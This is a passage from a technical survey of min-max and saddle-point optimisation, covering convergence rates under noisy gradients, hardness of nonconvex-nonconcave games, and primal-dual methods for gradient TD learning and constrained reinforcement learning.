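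In general, more samples are needed. Accelerated methods keep long steps, so noise accumulates over many steps. The stochastic form of the 2021 fast extragradient method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to bring ‖F‖ down to ε, again a rate of N^(−1/4).

### Anchoring with one sample per step

Anchoring supplies the missing pull without extra samples. Run anchored GDA twice from the same start, once with noise and once without, and let e be the difference between the two runs. The anchor cancels out of the difference, and monotonicity gives

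E‖e(t+1)‖² ≤ ((1 − β)² + η²L²)E‖e(t)‖² + η²σ².

The weight β of the anchor shrinks the difference at every step, whatever F is. For small β, the expected value of ‖e‖² stays near or below

η²σ²/(2β − η²L²).

Surina and colleagues' schedule for exact gradients, with η of order 1/√t and β of order 1/t, is too aggressive here. With γ = 2 in their notation, this level is σ²/(3L²) throughout the run.

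Shorter steps fix that but slow the noiseless run, in which ‖F‖ is of order βD/η. If β is of order 1/t and η is of order t^(−p), the noise contributes an error of order t^(1/2−p) and the noiseless run contributes one of order t^(p−1). The two orders are equal at p = 3/4, where both are t^(−1/4). Both estimates are accurate on xy, so no other p gives this method a better rate.

Sohrabi and colleagues proved this rate for unconstrained problems. Their accelerated method combines anchoring with an optimistic step, but the theorem for noisy gradients drops that step, because reusing old gradients also reuses their noise. What remains is a form of anchored GDA that applies the pull toward the start first and then takes the gradient at the resulting point. If the expected squared length of the noisy gradient is at most σ² + κ‖F(z)‖², with κ ≥ 1, then

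E‖F(z(T))‖² ≤ (1,570κL²D² + 8σ²/κ)/√(T + 1).

The noise may therefore grow with the gradient, and the user does not need to know T in advance. The proof compares the noisy run with a noiseless one, as above. Sohrabi and colleagues credit ChatGPT with finding a sign error in an earlier version and proposing this strategy. The constant is large. With L = D = σ = κ = 1, the bound takes about 2.5 million steps to drop below the gradient's possible starting size.

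They also tested the method on xy, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate. After 1,000 gradient evaluations starting from (1, 1), the method's ‖F‖² was nearly ten times smaller than any competitor's, and extragradient with unequal steps had barely moved. The settings probably account for much of that difference. With γ = 1/2 and η = 2/(t + 8), the recursion for unequal steps gives an expected ‖F‖² of about 0.006 after 1,000 gradient evaluations, whereas the best competitor in the test levelled off near 0.1.

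### Perturbation, and the price of not knowing T

Zheng and colleagues add curvature to the objective itself. They replace f with

f(x, y) + (τ/2)‖x‖² − (τ/2)‖y‖²

and apply ordinary stochastic extragradient or optimistic steps. They assume a smooth convex-concave f, noise of bounded variance and closed convex sets that need not be bounded. The best earlier rate for the gap under comparable assumptions was about T^(−1/7), and only on bounded sets.

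The curvature τ has to balance two errors. It moves the solution, which adds a gap of order τ, and the noise keeps the iterates at a distance of order √(η/τ) from the new solution. The effect of the starting point fades within T steps only if ητ is of order at least 1/T, so this distance is at best of order 1/(τ√T). If T is known, setting this equal to τ gives τ = T^(−1/4), and the gap of the last iterate is then of order T^(−1/4).

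If T is unknown, τ has to shrink during the run, and the solution of the perturbed problem moves by a distance of order 1/t at each step. The iterates close a fraction ητ of the remaining distance per step, so they trail the moving solution by about 1/(tητ). The three errors τ, √(η/τ) and 1/(tητ) now all have to be small. The best powers are τ ~ t^(−1/5) and η ~ t^(−3/5), which make all three errors t^(−1/5), the rate Zheng and colleagues prove for the restricted gap.

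For extragradient without constraints, they recover the t^(−1/4) rate by measuring ‖F‖. Lagging behind the perturbed solution as it moves does not hurt this measure, because a point far from that solution can still have a small gradient. The proof compares runs with and without noise, and they did not see how to extend it to problems with constraints.

Two months later, *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Kim and Alacaoglu, 2026) supplied the missing step by replacing the tangent residual with the gradient mapping, which is L times the distance that a projected gradient step of length 1/L would move the point. The comparison needs a measure that gives nearby points similar values, and the tangent residual can jump at the boundary. In the earlier example of minimising x over x ≥ 0, the tangent residual is 0 at x =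 0 but 1 at x = 0.001. The gradient mapping with L = 1 is 0 at x = 0 and 0.001 at x = 0.001. It never changes abruptly, and a small gradient mapping implies a small restricted gap.

With this measure, anchored GDA with projections converges at a rate of t^(−1/4) for both the gradient mapping and the gap, using one sample per step and no knowledge of T. The variance is allowed to grow with the squared distance from the starting point. This is important for constrained optimisation with a large matrix A, because sampling columns of A gives noise that grows with the variables, and neither x nor the multipliers have a natural bound.

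### Rates of 1/√T for the last iterate

Two papers from September 2026 combine anchoring with STORM. Each step evaluates one new sample at the current and previous points. The method therefore suits stored data or a simulation with a repeatable random seed, but not a game in which each noisy payoff appears once. Both papers also assume that the noise at nearby points is similar on average. Kim and Alacaoglu prove a last-iterate rate of 1/√T. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries*, prove the same order with a much smaller constant:

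E‖F(z(T))‖² ≤ 35(L̄²D² + σ²)/(T + 2),

where L̄² is L² plus the squared Lipschitz constant of the noise. With constraints, the tangent residual takes the place of ‖F‖.

Lee and Kim's other method, RRSEG, needs neither shared samples nor similar noise at nearby points. Like perturbed extragradient, it adds curvature, but it moves the centre of that curvature during the run. It starts with a slight curvature a₀ = 18L/T around the starting point, which shifts the solution so little that ‖F‖ at the shifted solution is at most a₀D. After every extragradient step, it adds more curvature around the new iterate. Since that iterate is already near the solution of the current modified problem, the extra curvature hardly moves the solution, but it counteracts noise more strongly. The curvature reaches L by the end of the run.

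The remaining cost is a logarithm. When the curvature is a, noise keeps the iterate at a distance of order σ√(log T)/(a√T) from the current solution. Adding curvature λ around a point at that distance changes the gradient at the solution by λ times the distance. Over the whole run, the ratios λ/a add up to about log(L/a₀), so the final ‖F‖ is of order

LD/T + σ(log T)^(3/2)/√T.

The guarantees differ greatly in size. After 10,000 steps on an unconstrained problem with L = D = σ = 1 and noise that does not depend on z, the bound on the root-mean-square ‖F‖ is 4.0 for the anchored method of Sohrabi and colleagues, 0.92 for RRSEG and 0.084 for Lee and Kim's combination of anchoring and STORM.

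| Method | Gradients per step | Needs T? | Measure | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged mirror-prox (Juditsky and colleagues) | 2 | Yes | Gap of the average | T^(−1/2) |
| Unequal steps, linear F (Hsieh and colleagues) | 2 | No | Distance | T^(−1/2) |
| Perturbed extragradient (Zheng and colleagues) | 2 | Yes | Restricted gap | T^(−1/4) |
| Perturbed extragradient (Zheng and colleagues) | 2 | No | Restricted gap | T^(−1/5) |
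| Anchored GDA, no constraints (Sohrabi and colleagues) | 1 | No | ‖F‖ | T^(−1/4) |
| Anchored GDA with constraints (Kim and Alacaoglu) | 1 | No | Restricted gap | T^(−1/4) |
| Anchoring and STORM (Lee and Kim) | 2, on one sample | No | Tangent residual | T^(−1/2) |
| RRSEG (Lee and Kim) | 2 | Yes | Tangent residual | T^(−1/2), times (log T)^(3/2) |

No lower bound shows that the exponent 1/4 is necessary. A 2019 result by Foster and colleagues implies that no method can guarantee ‖F‖ below the order of σ/√N after N samples. Lee and Kim extend the 2019 construction to show that at least part of the logarithm is unavoidable for a method that also keeps the fast LD/N term. For methods with a fixed number of queries per step, the necessary power of log N in the bound on ‖F‖² is between 1 and 3.

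RRSEG comes that close using fresh samples with bounded variance, the same oracle that Zheng and colleagues assume. It can also be run without knowing T, because restarting it with doubled run lengths preserves its rate. The slower exponent is therefore a property of methods that rely on a fixed anchor or a single perturbation. Those methods are simpler, and in a repeated game anchored GDA has the practical advantage of querying only one point per round.

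### Noise inside a maximum

The methods so far assume that the noisy gradient is unbiased, but constraints can make it biased even when the samples are not. In the augmented flow for inequalities that Qu and Li analysed, the multiplier moves toward max{λ + ρg(x), 0}. If g(x) is an average over data, a simple approach is to replace it with an unbiased sampled value ĝ. The maximum then discards errors that push its argument below zero but keeps those that push it up, so the result is too large on average.

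Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium bias and convergence in augmented primal—dual dynamics with sampled constraints*, give an example in which the dynamics settle at the wrong point. With particular numbers, the task is to minimise x²/2 − x subject to x ≤ 0. The solution is x = 0 with multiplier λ = 1. Let ρ = 1 and let each reading of the constraint be off by +3 or −3 with equal probability. While λ + x lies between −3 and 3, the sampled maximum averages

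(λ + x + 3)/2.

At the true solution this is 2, not 1, so λ rises and pushes x down. The averaged motion has a stable equilibrium at x = −1, λ = 2, where the cost is 1.5 instead of 0. The constraint is slack at this point, so a feasibility check would not reveal the error. However, the multiplier is positive, which violates the KKT conditions for a slack constraint.

Shorter steps do not remove this bias, because it is part of the average direction of motion. Liu and colleagues show that the true solution remains an equilibrium only if the noise never carries the argument of the maximum across zero. In the example, errors of ±1 or less would be harmless, but normally distributed errors always cause some bias. When the argument is zero and each reading has standard deviation σ, averaging B samples leaves a bias of ρσ/√(2πB), so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples. The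 ordinary projected update, max{λ + ηĝ, 0}, is less affected because the noise inside the maximum shrinks with the step size.

Their repair is to average before taking the maximum. The method keeps a running estimate of the constraint value,

y(t+1) = (1 − γ)y(t) + γĝ(x(t+1)),

and uses y in place of ĝ. The weight γ shrinks more slowly than the optimisation step, so the estimate keeps up with the moving x while the noise averages out. For smooth convex problems whose constraint functions have bounded and Lipschitz derivatives, Liu and colleagues prove that x and λ converge with probability one to a single KKT point, even if there are several. The number of samples per step stays fixed, but the theorem gives no rate.

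## From 2020: Objectives that are not convex-concave

The rates for exact and noisy gradients all assume a convex-concave f. When x and y are the weights of neural networks, f is usually neither convex in x nor concave in y, so these rates are no longer guaranteed. The max-min can also be lower than the min-max, and a saddle point may not exist, as in the earlier example of (x − y)² on the unit square. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, prove that even deciding whether an approximate saddle point exists is NP-hard, so an efficient test that works for every f is very unlikely to exist.

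A zero of F need not be a solution either. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example sin(x + y). Wherever F is zero, this function has a maximum in both variables or a minimum in both, so one player can always gain by a small move.

Without a saddle point, the order in which the players move matters. The classifier moves first in adversarial training, and the generator moves first in the standard formulation of a GAN. Let φ(x) be the maximum of f(x, y) over y. The natural target is then a pair (x, y) in which x minimises φ and y is a best reply to x. Jin and colleagues call such a pair a global minimax point. One always exists if f is continuous and the permitted sets are closed and bounded.

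F can be nonzero even at a global minimax point. An example is f = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. The best x is 0, and the best replies to it are y = π and y = −π. At (0, π), a gradient step for player one treats y as fixed and reduces x to lower f, but player two would then switch to −π and raise f above its old value.

### Local Nash and local minimax points

Finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, so most work settles for local solutions. A local Nash point satisfies the definition of a saddle point against all sufficiently small moves by either player. A local minimax point instead allows y to respond to x. It requires y* to be a local maximum of f(x*, ·), and x* to be a local minimum of

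highest value of f(x, y) over y within ε of y*,

for every sufficiently small ε > 0.

When x and y are single numbers and F is zero, second derivatives give simple tests. Both kinds of point need downward curvature in y, fᵧᵧ < 0. A local Nash point also needs fₓₓ > 0, while a local minimax point needs

fₓₓ − fₓᵧ²/fᵧᵧ > 0,

which is the curvature in x when y follows its best reply. (These strict inequalities are sufficient but not quite necessary.)

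In Jin and colleagues' example, f = −x² + 5xy − y², the origin is a local minimax point but not a local Nash point. If y stays at 0, player one can lower f by moving x away from 0, which rules out a local Nash point. If player two instead gives the best reply to each x, y = 5x/2, then f equals 5.25x², and player one's best choice is x = 0.

Every local Nash point is also a local minimax point, but some functions have neither. Jin and colleagues prove that a global minimax point is also a local minimax point if, for each x, every local maximum of f in y is global and f is strongly concave in y near that maximum.

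### Letting y move faster

A method that moves x and y at the same speed may not give y time to respond. Timescale separation speeds up y by a factor r:

dx/dt = −∇ₓf, dy/dt = r∇ᵧf.

In the example this becomes

dx/dt = 2x − 5y, dy/dt = r(5x − 2y).

The matrix of this system has trace 2 − 2r and determinant 21r, so nearby paths converge to the origin exactly when r > 1. At r = 1 the path follows an ellipse forever, and at r = 2 the error decays like e^(−t). When r is very large, y stays close to 5x/2 and x follows dx/dt = −10.5x, which is gradient descent on φ(x) = 5.25x².

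No single ratio works for every function. For −ax² + bxy − y² with a > 0 and b² > 4a, the origin is a local minimax point, but it is stable only if r > a. Conversely, Jin and colleagues show that for any fixed r, some functions have stable points that are not local solutions, whichever player moves first. The stable points match the strict local minimax points only in the limit as r goes to infinity, and even then there may be exceptions where the matrix of second derivatives in y is singular.

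These results are local and apply to small steps. Jin and colleagues prove them but do not test them on networks. The eigenvalues that Mescheder and colleagues measured on a trained GAN are relevant to stability, but they do not show which kind of point training had reached.

### When f is concave in y

If f is concave in y for every x, player two's problem is tractable, and the remaining difficulty is that φ may be nonconvex. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) proved that GDA with a smaller step size for x than for y finds a nearly stationary point of φ.

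The argument is clearest when f is μ-strongly concave in y. With κ = L/μ, the best reply then moves at most κ times as far as x. If x moves slowly enough, gradient ascent keeps y close to the best reply, and the x-step is approximately gradient descent on φ. With a y-step of order 1/L and an x-step of order 1/(κ²L), GDA reaches a point where ‖∇φ‖ is at most ε after on the order of κ²/ε² gradient evaluations.

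Without strong concavity, the best reply can jump and φ can have kinks. For f = xy with y between −1 and 1, φ(x) = |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the solution. Asking for a small slope would mean asking for an exact answer. Lin and colleagues therefore use the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of φ:

lowest value over w of φ(w) + L‖w − x‖².

If the gradient of this envelope has length at most ε, then x is within ε/(2L) of a point where φ has a subgradient of length at most ε. For φ(x) = |x| with L = 1 and ε < 1, the gradient condition is |x| ≤ ε/2.

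In this setting, GDA needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ exact gradients or 1/ε⁸ noisy ones. The ratio of the x-step to the y-step is of order ε⁴. The proof compares y with one fixed best reply over a block of steps, during which x barely moves.

The guarantee applies only to x, at a randomly chosen iterate. For example, on the objective xy with y between −1 and 1, a y-step of 1 and an x-step of 0.0001 keep x within about 0.01 of the solution in the long run, but y keeps swinging between −1 and 1. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) extended the analysis to nonsmooth problems.

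More complicated methods had already reached 1/ε³ with exact gradients, up to logarithms, in 2019, and SAPD+ later reached 1/ε⁶ with noisy gradients. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proved that these orders are the best possible for methods that change a coordinate only after some gradient has had a nonzero entry there. In its hard example, a method can reach each new coordinate of x only after working through a chain of coordinates of y. In the same month, *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2026) raised the lower bound for noisy, strongly concave problems from κ^(1/3)/ε⁴ to κ/ε⁴, which matches existing methods.

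| f in y | GDA, exact | Best order, exact | GDA, noisy | Best order, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | κ²/ε² | √κ/ε² | κ³/ε⁴ | κ/ε⁴ |
| Concave | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁸ | 1/ε⁶ |

Minimising a smooth nonconvex function, with no maximisation, takes on the order of 1/ε² exact gradients or 1/ε⁴ noisy ones to reach accuracy ε. With exact gradients, making ε ten times smaller therefore multiplies the work by 100. If the problem also involves maximising over a variable in which the objective is concave, the same change multiplies the work by 1,000 for the best method and the guaranteed bound for GDA by a million.

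Lin and colleagues also trained robust image classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. GDA with unequal step sizes reached higher test accuracy in the same time than a method with 20 ascent steps per descent step. The objective penalized the attacker for changing the images, and a large enough penalty makes the attacker's problem strongly concave. Lin and colleagues compared training speed but did not check whether their penalty was large enough.

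### Cycles that contain no solution

When f is not concave in y either, a method can settle into a cycle that contains no zero of F. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, need only a slight change to xy to produce one:

f(x, y) = xy + c(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with a small c > 0.

Along the flow,

d/dt ½(x² + y²) = c(y² − y⁴).

The average of the right-hand side over a circle of radius R is c(R²/2 − 3R⁴/8). This average is positive for R² < 4/3 and negative for R² > 4/3, so paths approach a cycle near radius 1.15 from both sides. F is zero only at the origin, which repels nearby paths.

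Extragradient and the optimistic gradient method do not avoid this problem if their steps shrink to zero. Their look-ahead changes the direction of motion by an amount of order η, so in the long run they follow the same flow as GDA. Hsieh and colleagues prove that, even with noise, all these methods, including their alternating versions, converge with high probability to any attractor of the flow when they start near it with small enough steps. In simulations, constant steps and Adam also failed on their examples.

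A second example has a stable zero of F near (0.08, 0.4), but an unstable cycle surrounds it and keeps paths that start outside the cycle from reaching it. Hsieh and colleagues call this point desirable, but f curves upward in y there, so it is a local solution only if player two moves first.

These examples rule out a general guarantee that such methods reach a zero of F. Hsieh and colleagues say it is an open question whether cycles of this kind cause trouble in real GANs.

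### How hard it is to find a local solution

In minimisation, gradient descent finds an approximate local solution quickly because every step with a gradient longer than ε lowers f by at least an amount of order ε²/L, and f is bounded below. In a min-max problem, player two's steps raise f again, so this argument no longer limits the number of steps. A cleverer method might still always find an approximate local solution quickly.

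Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis showed that the difficulty extends beyond GDA. They considered points where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ, where δ < √(2ε/L). Such points always exist on a closed, bounded, convex set, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player game. No known algorithm solves the hardest problems in this class in polynomial time. They also proved that any method that queries only the values and gradients of f needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

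Both results used coupled constraints, under which one player's permitted moves depend on the other's choice. The coupling does much of the work. Suppose

f(x, y) = ⟨G(x), x − y⟩

and the constraints force x and y to be nearly equal. Both players' first-order conditions then reduce approximately to the variational inequality for G, which can be any smooth vector field and need not be monotone. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that when the players have different constraints of this kind, even a bilinear f can be hard.

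Adversarial training and GANs usually have product constraints, where each player's permitted set is fixed. Three papers extended the hardness to this case in 2026, with x and y each in a box:

- In February, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that finding an approximate first-order solution is PPAD-hard. At such a point, neither player has a permitted direction that improves their outcome by more than ε to first order.
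- In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved an exponential lower bound on queries. It holds even for methods with unlimited computation between queries.
- In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic f, even when each variable appears in at most three terms.

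The query bound rules out any method that works on every smooth f with a number of queries polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε. The PPAD results rule out polynomial-time methods if PPAD contains problems no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Neither result shows that a typical network's loss is a hard case, or excludes methods that always succeed but sometimes take exponentially long.

### A loop of equilibria

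A different obstacle remains even with unlimited computation. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, ask whether a continuous update rule can leave every exact first-order solution fixed and make the whole set of them attract every starting point stably. Their example, with signs changed so that x minimises, has x and y in the cube [0, 1]³ and

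f(x, y) = h(x) − ½‖x − y‖²,

h(x) = x₂ − x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₂x₃.

Player two's best reply is y = x. The first-order solutions satisfy this equation, with x either at the centre of the cube or on the loop of six edges through (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,1), (0,1,1) and (0,0,1).

We can see why the rule cannot exist by picturing a soap film stretched across the loop, inside the box of all pairs (x, y). The rule moves the film continuously and keeps its edge fixed. If the set of solutions stably attracted every starting point, then after enough steps the whole film would lie in a thin tube around the loop, still unbroken and attached at its edge. This is impossible because any unbroken film with that edge must cross the hole in the middle of the loop.

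The theorem covers GDA, extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods, including versions whose steps vary over time. It also rules out a continuous Lyapunov function that is zero exactly on the set of solutions and decreases at every step elsewhere. The theorem still holds under small changes to f and when the definition of a solution allows a small tolerance. It does not apply to randomised or discontinuous methods, to methods that move along the loop, or to methods designed to find one selected solution.

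For someone who just wants a good x, this game is easy. Since player two's best reply is y = x, φ(x) equals h(x), which can be rewritten as

h(x) = (1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₃) + x₁(1 − x₂)x₃.

It is zero on the loop and positive everywhere else in the cube, so every x on the loop is optimal. Gradient descent on h with small steps reaches the loop from almost every start. The exceptions lie on the diagonal from (0,1,0) to (1,0,1), where gradient descent moves to the centre.

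### Conditions weaker than monotonicity

Extragradient does not need full monotonicity. The proof of its convergence used monotonicity only to compare the trial point with a solution, so it is enough that some z* satisfies the Minty condition,

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for all z.

The smallest ‖F‖ among the iterates then still falls at rate 1/√T. But Lin and colleagues note that this condition can fail even when f is strongly concave in y. For example, if f is −x² + 5xy − y² and z* is the origin, the inner product is 2y² − 2x², so the condition fails.

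*Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (2020) uses the weak Minty condition, which allows some outward push:

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −ρ‖F(z)‖², with ρ > 0.

Its method, EG+, takes a trial step γ that is longer than the update step η. Repeating the extragradient proof with these two steps gives

‖z′ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − ηγ(1 − γ²L²)‖F(z)‖² − η(γ − η − 2ρ)‖F(w)‖².

The distance to z* therefore cannot grow if γ < 1/L and η ≤ γ − 2ρ. Such step sizes exist whenever ρ < 1/(2L). For example, −x² + 10xy − y² has ρ = 1/48 and L = 12, so it meets this condition. According to *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022), EG+ reaches the rate 1/√T on unconstrained problems, and a later version reaches the same rate on constrained ones.

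The trial step must stay above 2ρ, but the usual remedy for noise is to shrink both the trial and update steps. Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues (2023), in *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size*, keep the trial step fixed and shrink only the update step. With one extra oracle query per iteration, their methods converge with probability one.

A zero of F may not solve the min-max problem, even locally. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher's first example satisfies the weak Minty condition with ρ = c and z* at the origin. For small c, EG+ with a long enough trial step therefore escapes the cycle and converges to the origin from any start in a moderate region. But f has a local minimum in y at the origin, so player two, who maximizes f, could do better by changing y.

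The Dirac-GAN satisfies the Minty condition, since its inner product is always zero, but the condition is much harder to check for a real network because the inequality has to hold at every setting of the weights, relative to an unknown z*. There is also reason to doubt that it holds, because networks have many equivalent weight settings, such as the sign-flipped pair in the tanh example. Suppose F is zero at a second point z₂ and its matrix of derivatives there is invertible. Then some small move away from z₂ makes ⟨F(z), z₂ − z*⟩ negative by an amount proportional to the move, while ‖F(z)‖² grows only with the square of the move, so both Minty conditions fail near z₂. The conditions can therefore hold globally only if the matrix is not invertible at these other solutions, though they may still hold in a region around one solution.

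### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition replaces strong convexity. A function h satisfies it if, for some μ > 0,

½‖∇h(x)‖² ≥ μ(h(x) − lowest value of h) for all x.

Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the gradient can vanish only at a global minimum, and gradient descent converges at a linear rate. The function x² + 3 sin² x satisfies the condition but is not convex. If −f satisfies it in y for each x, each step of gradient ascent reduces the gap between f(x, y) and its maximum over y by a fixed fraction. As under strong concavity, y can then stay close to a best response while x changes slowly.

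Mądry and colleagues' experiments on adversarial training give indirect evidence about this one-sided condition. Their attack found separate maxima with nearly equal losses. The PL condition would require the losses to be exactly equal, so it holds at best approximately in these experiments.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) derives a PL condition for both players in a game between two neural networks from their architecture and random initialisation, instead of assuming it. The condition holds near a suitable initialisation. With suitable fixed learning rates, the weights stay in that region and reach a saddle point, with a probability of failure that falls exponentially with the networks' width. The guarantee applies only to sufficiently wide networks whose weights stay close to their initial values.

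## 2009 to 2026: Constraints and games in the training of agents and language models

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and each action earns a reward. Several of these training problems are convex-concave when a linear formula or a table of probabilities represents the unknowns, but usually not when a neural network does.

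### Estimating values

The value of a state is the total reward that a policy will collect from there on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Let the estimate be linear, φᵀθ, where φ lists the features of the state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning compares this estimate with the reward r plus the discounted estimate for the next state, whose features are φ′:

δ = r + γφ′ᵀθ − φᵀθ.

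It then adds ηδφ to θ. On average, θ moves along b − Aθ, where

b = average of rφ, A = average of φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ.

TD learning can diverge when the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. In a two-state example, a single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero, so the correct θ is 0. If γ = 0.9 and the data contain both states equally often, A is −0.2, so TD learning follows dθ/dt = 0.2θ and diverges.

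Sutton, Szepesvári and Maei introduced gradient TD methods in 2009 to solve this problem. GTD2, which an earlier section described as a noisy version of GDA, adds a second variable λ:

f(θ, λ) = λᵀ(b − Aθ) − ½λᵀCλ, where C = average of φφᵀ.

For a fixed θ, the best λ is C⁻¹(b − Aθ), and the maximum is ½(b − Aθ)ᵀC⁻¹(b − Aθ). This is a weighted squared error, so the sign of A no longer matters. Replacing each average with one observed transition gives the GTD2 step:

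θ ← θ + η(φ − γφ′)(φᵀλ),

λ ← λ + η(δ − φᵀλ)φ.

(When another policy generates the data, r and φ′ are also multiplied by a weight that corrects for the difference in action probabilities.) In the two-state example, C is 2.5 and the flow converges like e^(−0.016t). Convergence is slow because the rate depends on A², and A is small.

The function f is curved in λ and linear in θ, so θ acts as the multiplier for the constraint Aᵀλ = 0. By Qu and Li's theorem, the flow therefore converges exponentially if C and A are both nonsingular. The Borkar-Meyn theorem shows that the noisy steps also converge, but it doesn't give a rate. C is nonsingular whenever no feature is redundant, but A can still be singular. In the example, A is 0 if the first state makes up a third of the data. Every θ then minimises the squared error, and the averaged motion leaves θ unchanged.

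Lee and colleagues proposed variants with curvature in θ. Their GTD4 uses

(τ/2)θᵀCθ + λᵀ(b − Aθ) − ½λᵀCλ,

and GTD5 has θᵀθ in place of θᵀCθ. Both tended to converge faster than GTD2 on 5,000 randomly generated problems, though the extra term biases the solution. Lee and colleagues still assumed a nonsingular A. For the convergence of GTD4 this is unnecessary, because with τ > 0 and a nonsingular C the function is strongly convex-concave whatever A is.

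Na and Lee (2026), in *R-GTD*, dropped the assumption. Their method allows the constraint to be violated by Cw and adds the penalty (c/2)wᵀCw to the objective. Minimising over w leaves GTD4's problem with τ = 1/c, apart from a rescaling of λ, so both methods have the same solution for θ. The new part is the analysis of which solution the method selects when A is singular. As c grows, the solution approaches the minimiser of GTD2's error whose predicted values have the smallest mean square. Na and Lee describe this limit as an ordinary orthogonal projection, which is not correct in general. For example, if the minimisers are the points (x, 1) and C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the limit is (−1/2, 1), while the projection is (0, 1).

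Na and Lee bound the bias by a constant times 1/c, but the constant can be large. With A = −0.2 and C = 2.5, R-GTD divides the correct θ by 1 + 156/c. At c = 1 the estimate is 1/157 of the correct value, and c has to exceed 1,400 to bring the error below 10%. Na and Lee's main experiment used c between 0.2 and 1 on a problem where A was singular to within rounding error. R-GTD converged stably toward the correct solution over 30 runs. However, the runs started with an error in a direction that A maps to almost zero, which suits a method that pulls θ toward zero.

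Finding the best policy is also a saddle-point problem. It can be written as a linear programme that minimises a weighted sum of the state values V(s). For every action, V(s) must be at least the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The multiplier for state s and action a measures how often the best policy visits s and chooses a, so the multipliers determine the policy. The Lagrangian is bilinear, so plain GDA would spiral outward.

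Wolter and Sutter (2025), in *A Two-Timescale Primal-Dual Framework for Reinforcement Learning via Online Dual Variable Guidance*, add a term that is strongly concave in the multipliers and update the primal and dual variables at different speeds. Their data come from one continuous run of the agent, so successive samples are correlated, and the policy changes as the agent learns. They prove that the method converges with probability one to the solution of the modified problem. If the agent keeps visiting every state and action often enough, the expected squared error of the multipliers falls like t^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The theorems require a table with a separate entry for every state and action.

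### Multipliers that overshoot

A constrained agent maximises its expected reward J while keeping an expected cost J_C, such as the number of collisions, at or below a limit d. The usual method takes policy steps on J − λJ_C and updates the multiplier by

λ ← max{0, λ + η(J_C − d)}.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that updating the multiplier λ this way is integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising. By the time the cost reaches the limit, λ is too high and pushes the cost well below it. Then λ falls until the cost has risen past the limit again. The multiplier lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, as one variable lags behind the other for the objective xy.

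Convergence proofs for such agents have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. The agent can therefore try many unsafe policies before the penalty takes effect, which matters if the agent is a physical robot.

Stooke and colleagues replaced the update with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max{0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·∂}.

Here, I is the running total of J_C − d, reset to zero whenever it would become negative, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The first term responds to the current violation, and the last counters a rising cost before it leads to another violation.

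For an equality constraint, the proportional term changes the gradient in the same way as the quadratic penalty in an augmented Lagrangian. Stooke and colleagues list an extra second-derivative term as a drawback of the penalty, but their method contains the same term inside λ. The controller's practical advantage is that it changes only the multiplier's update, so the policy's training code stays the same.

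They tested the controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move toward goals among hazards. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change it. With the ordinary multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot in most environments. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation for a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed it, but λ then swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward. The derivative term prevented the remaining overshoot. They measured violations throughout training, which is the right test for an agent that must be safe while it learns, but compared averages over only four runs per setting. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the controller also adds settings to tune.

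Ordinary momentum makes the problem worse. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues prove in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) that positive momentum on the multiplier is equivalent to a controller with a negative proportional term. Such a controller raises λ faster when the violation is shrinking and more slowly when it is growing. A controller with equal proportional and integral gains is the optimistic gradient method, applied to the multiplier alone.

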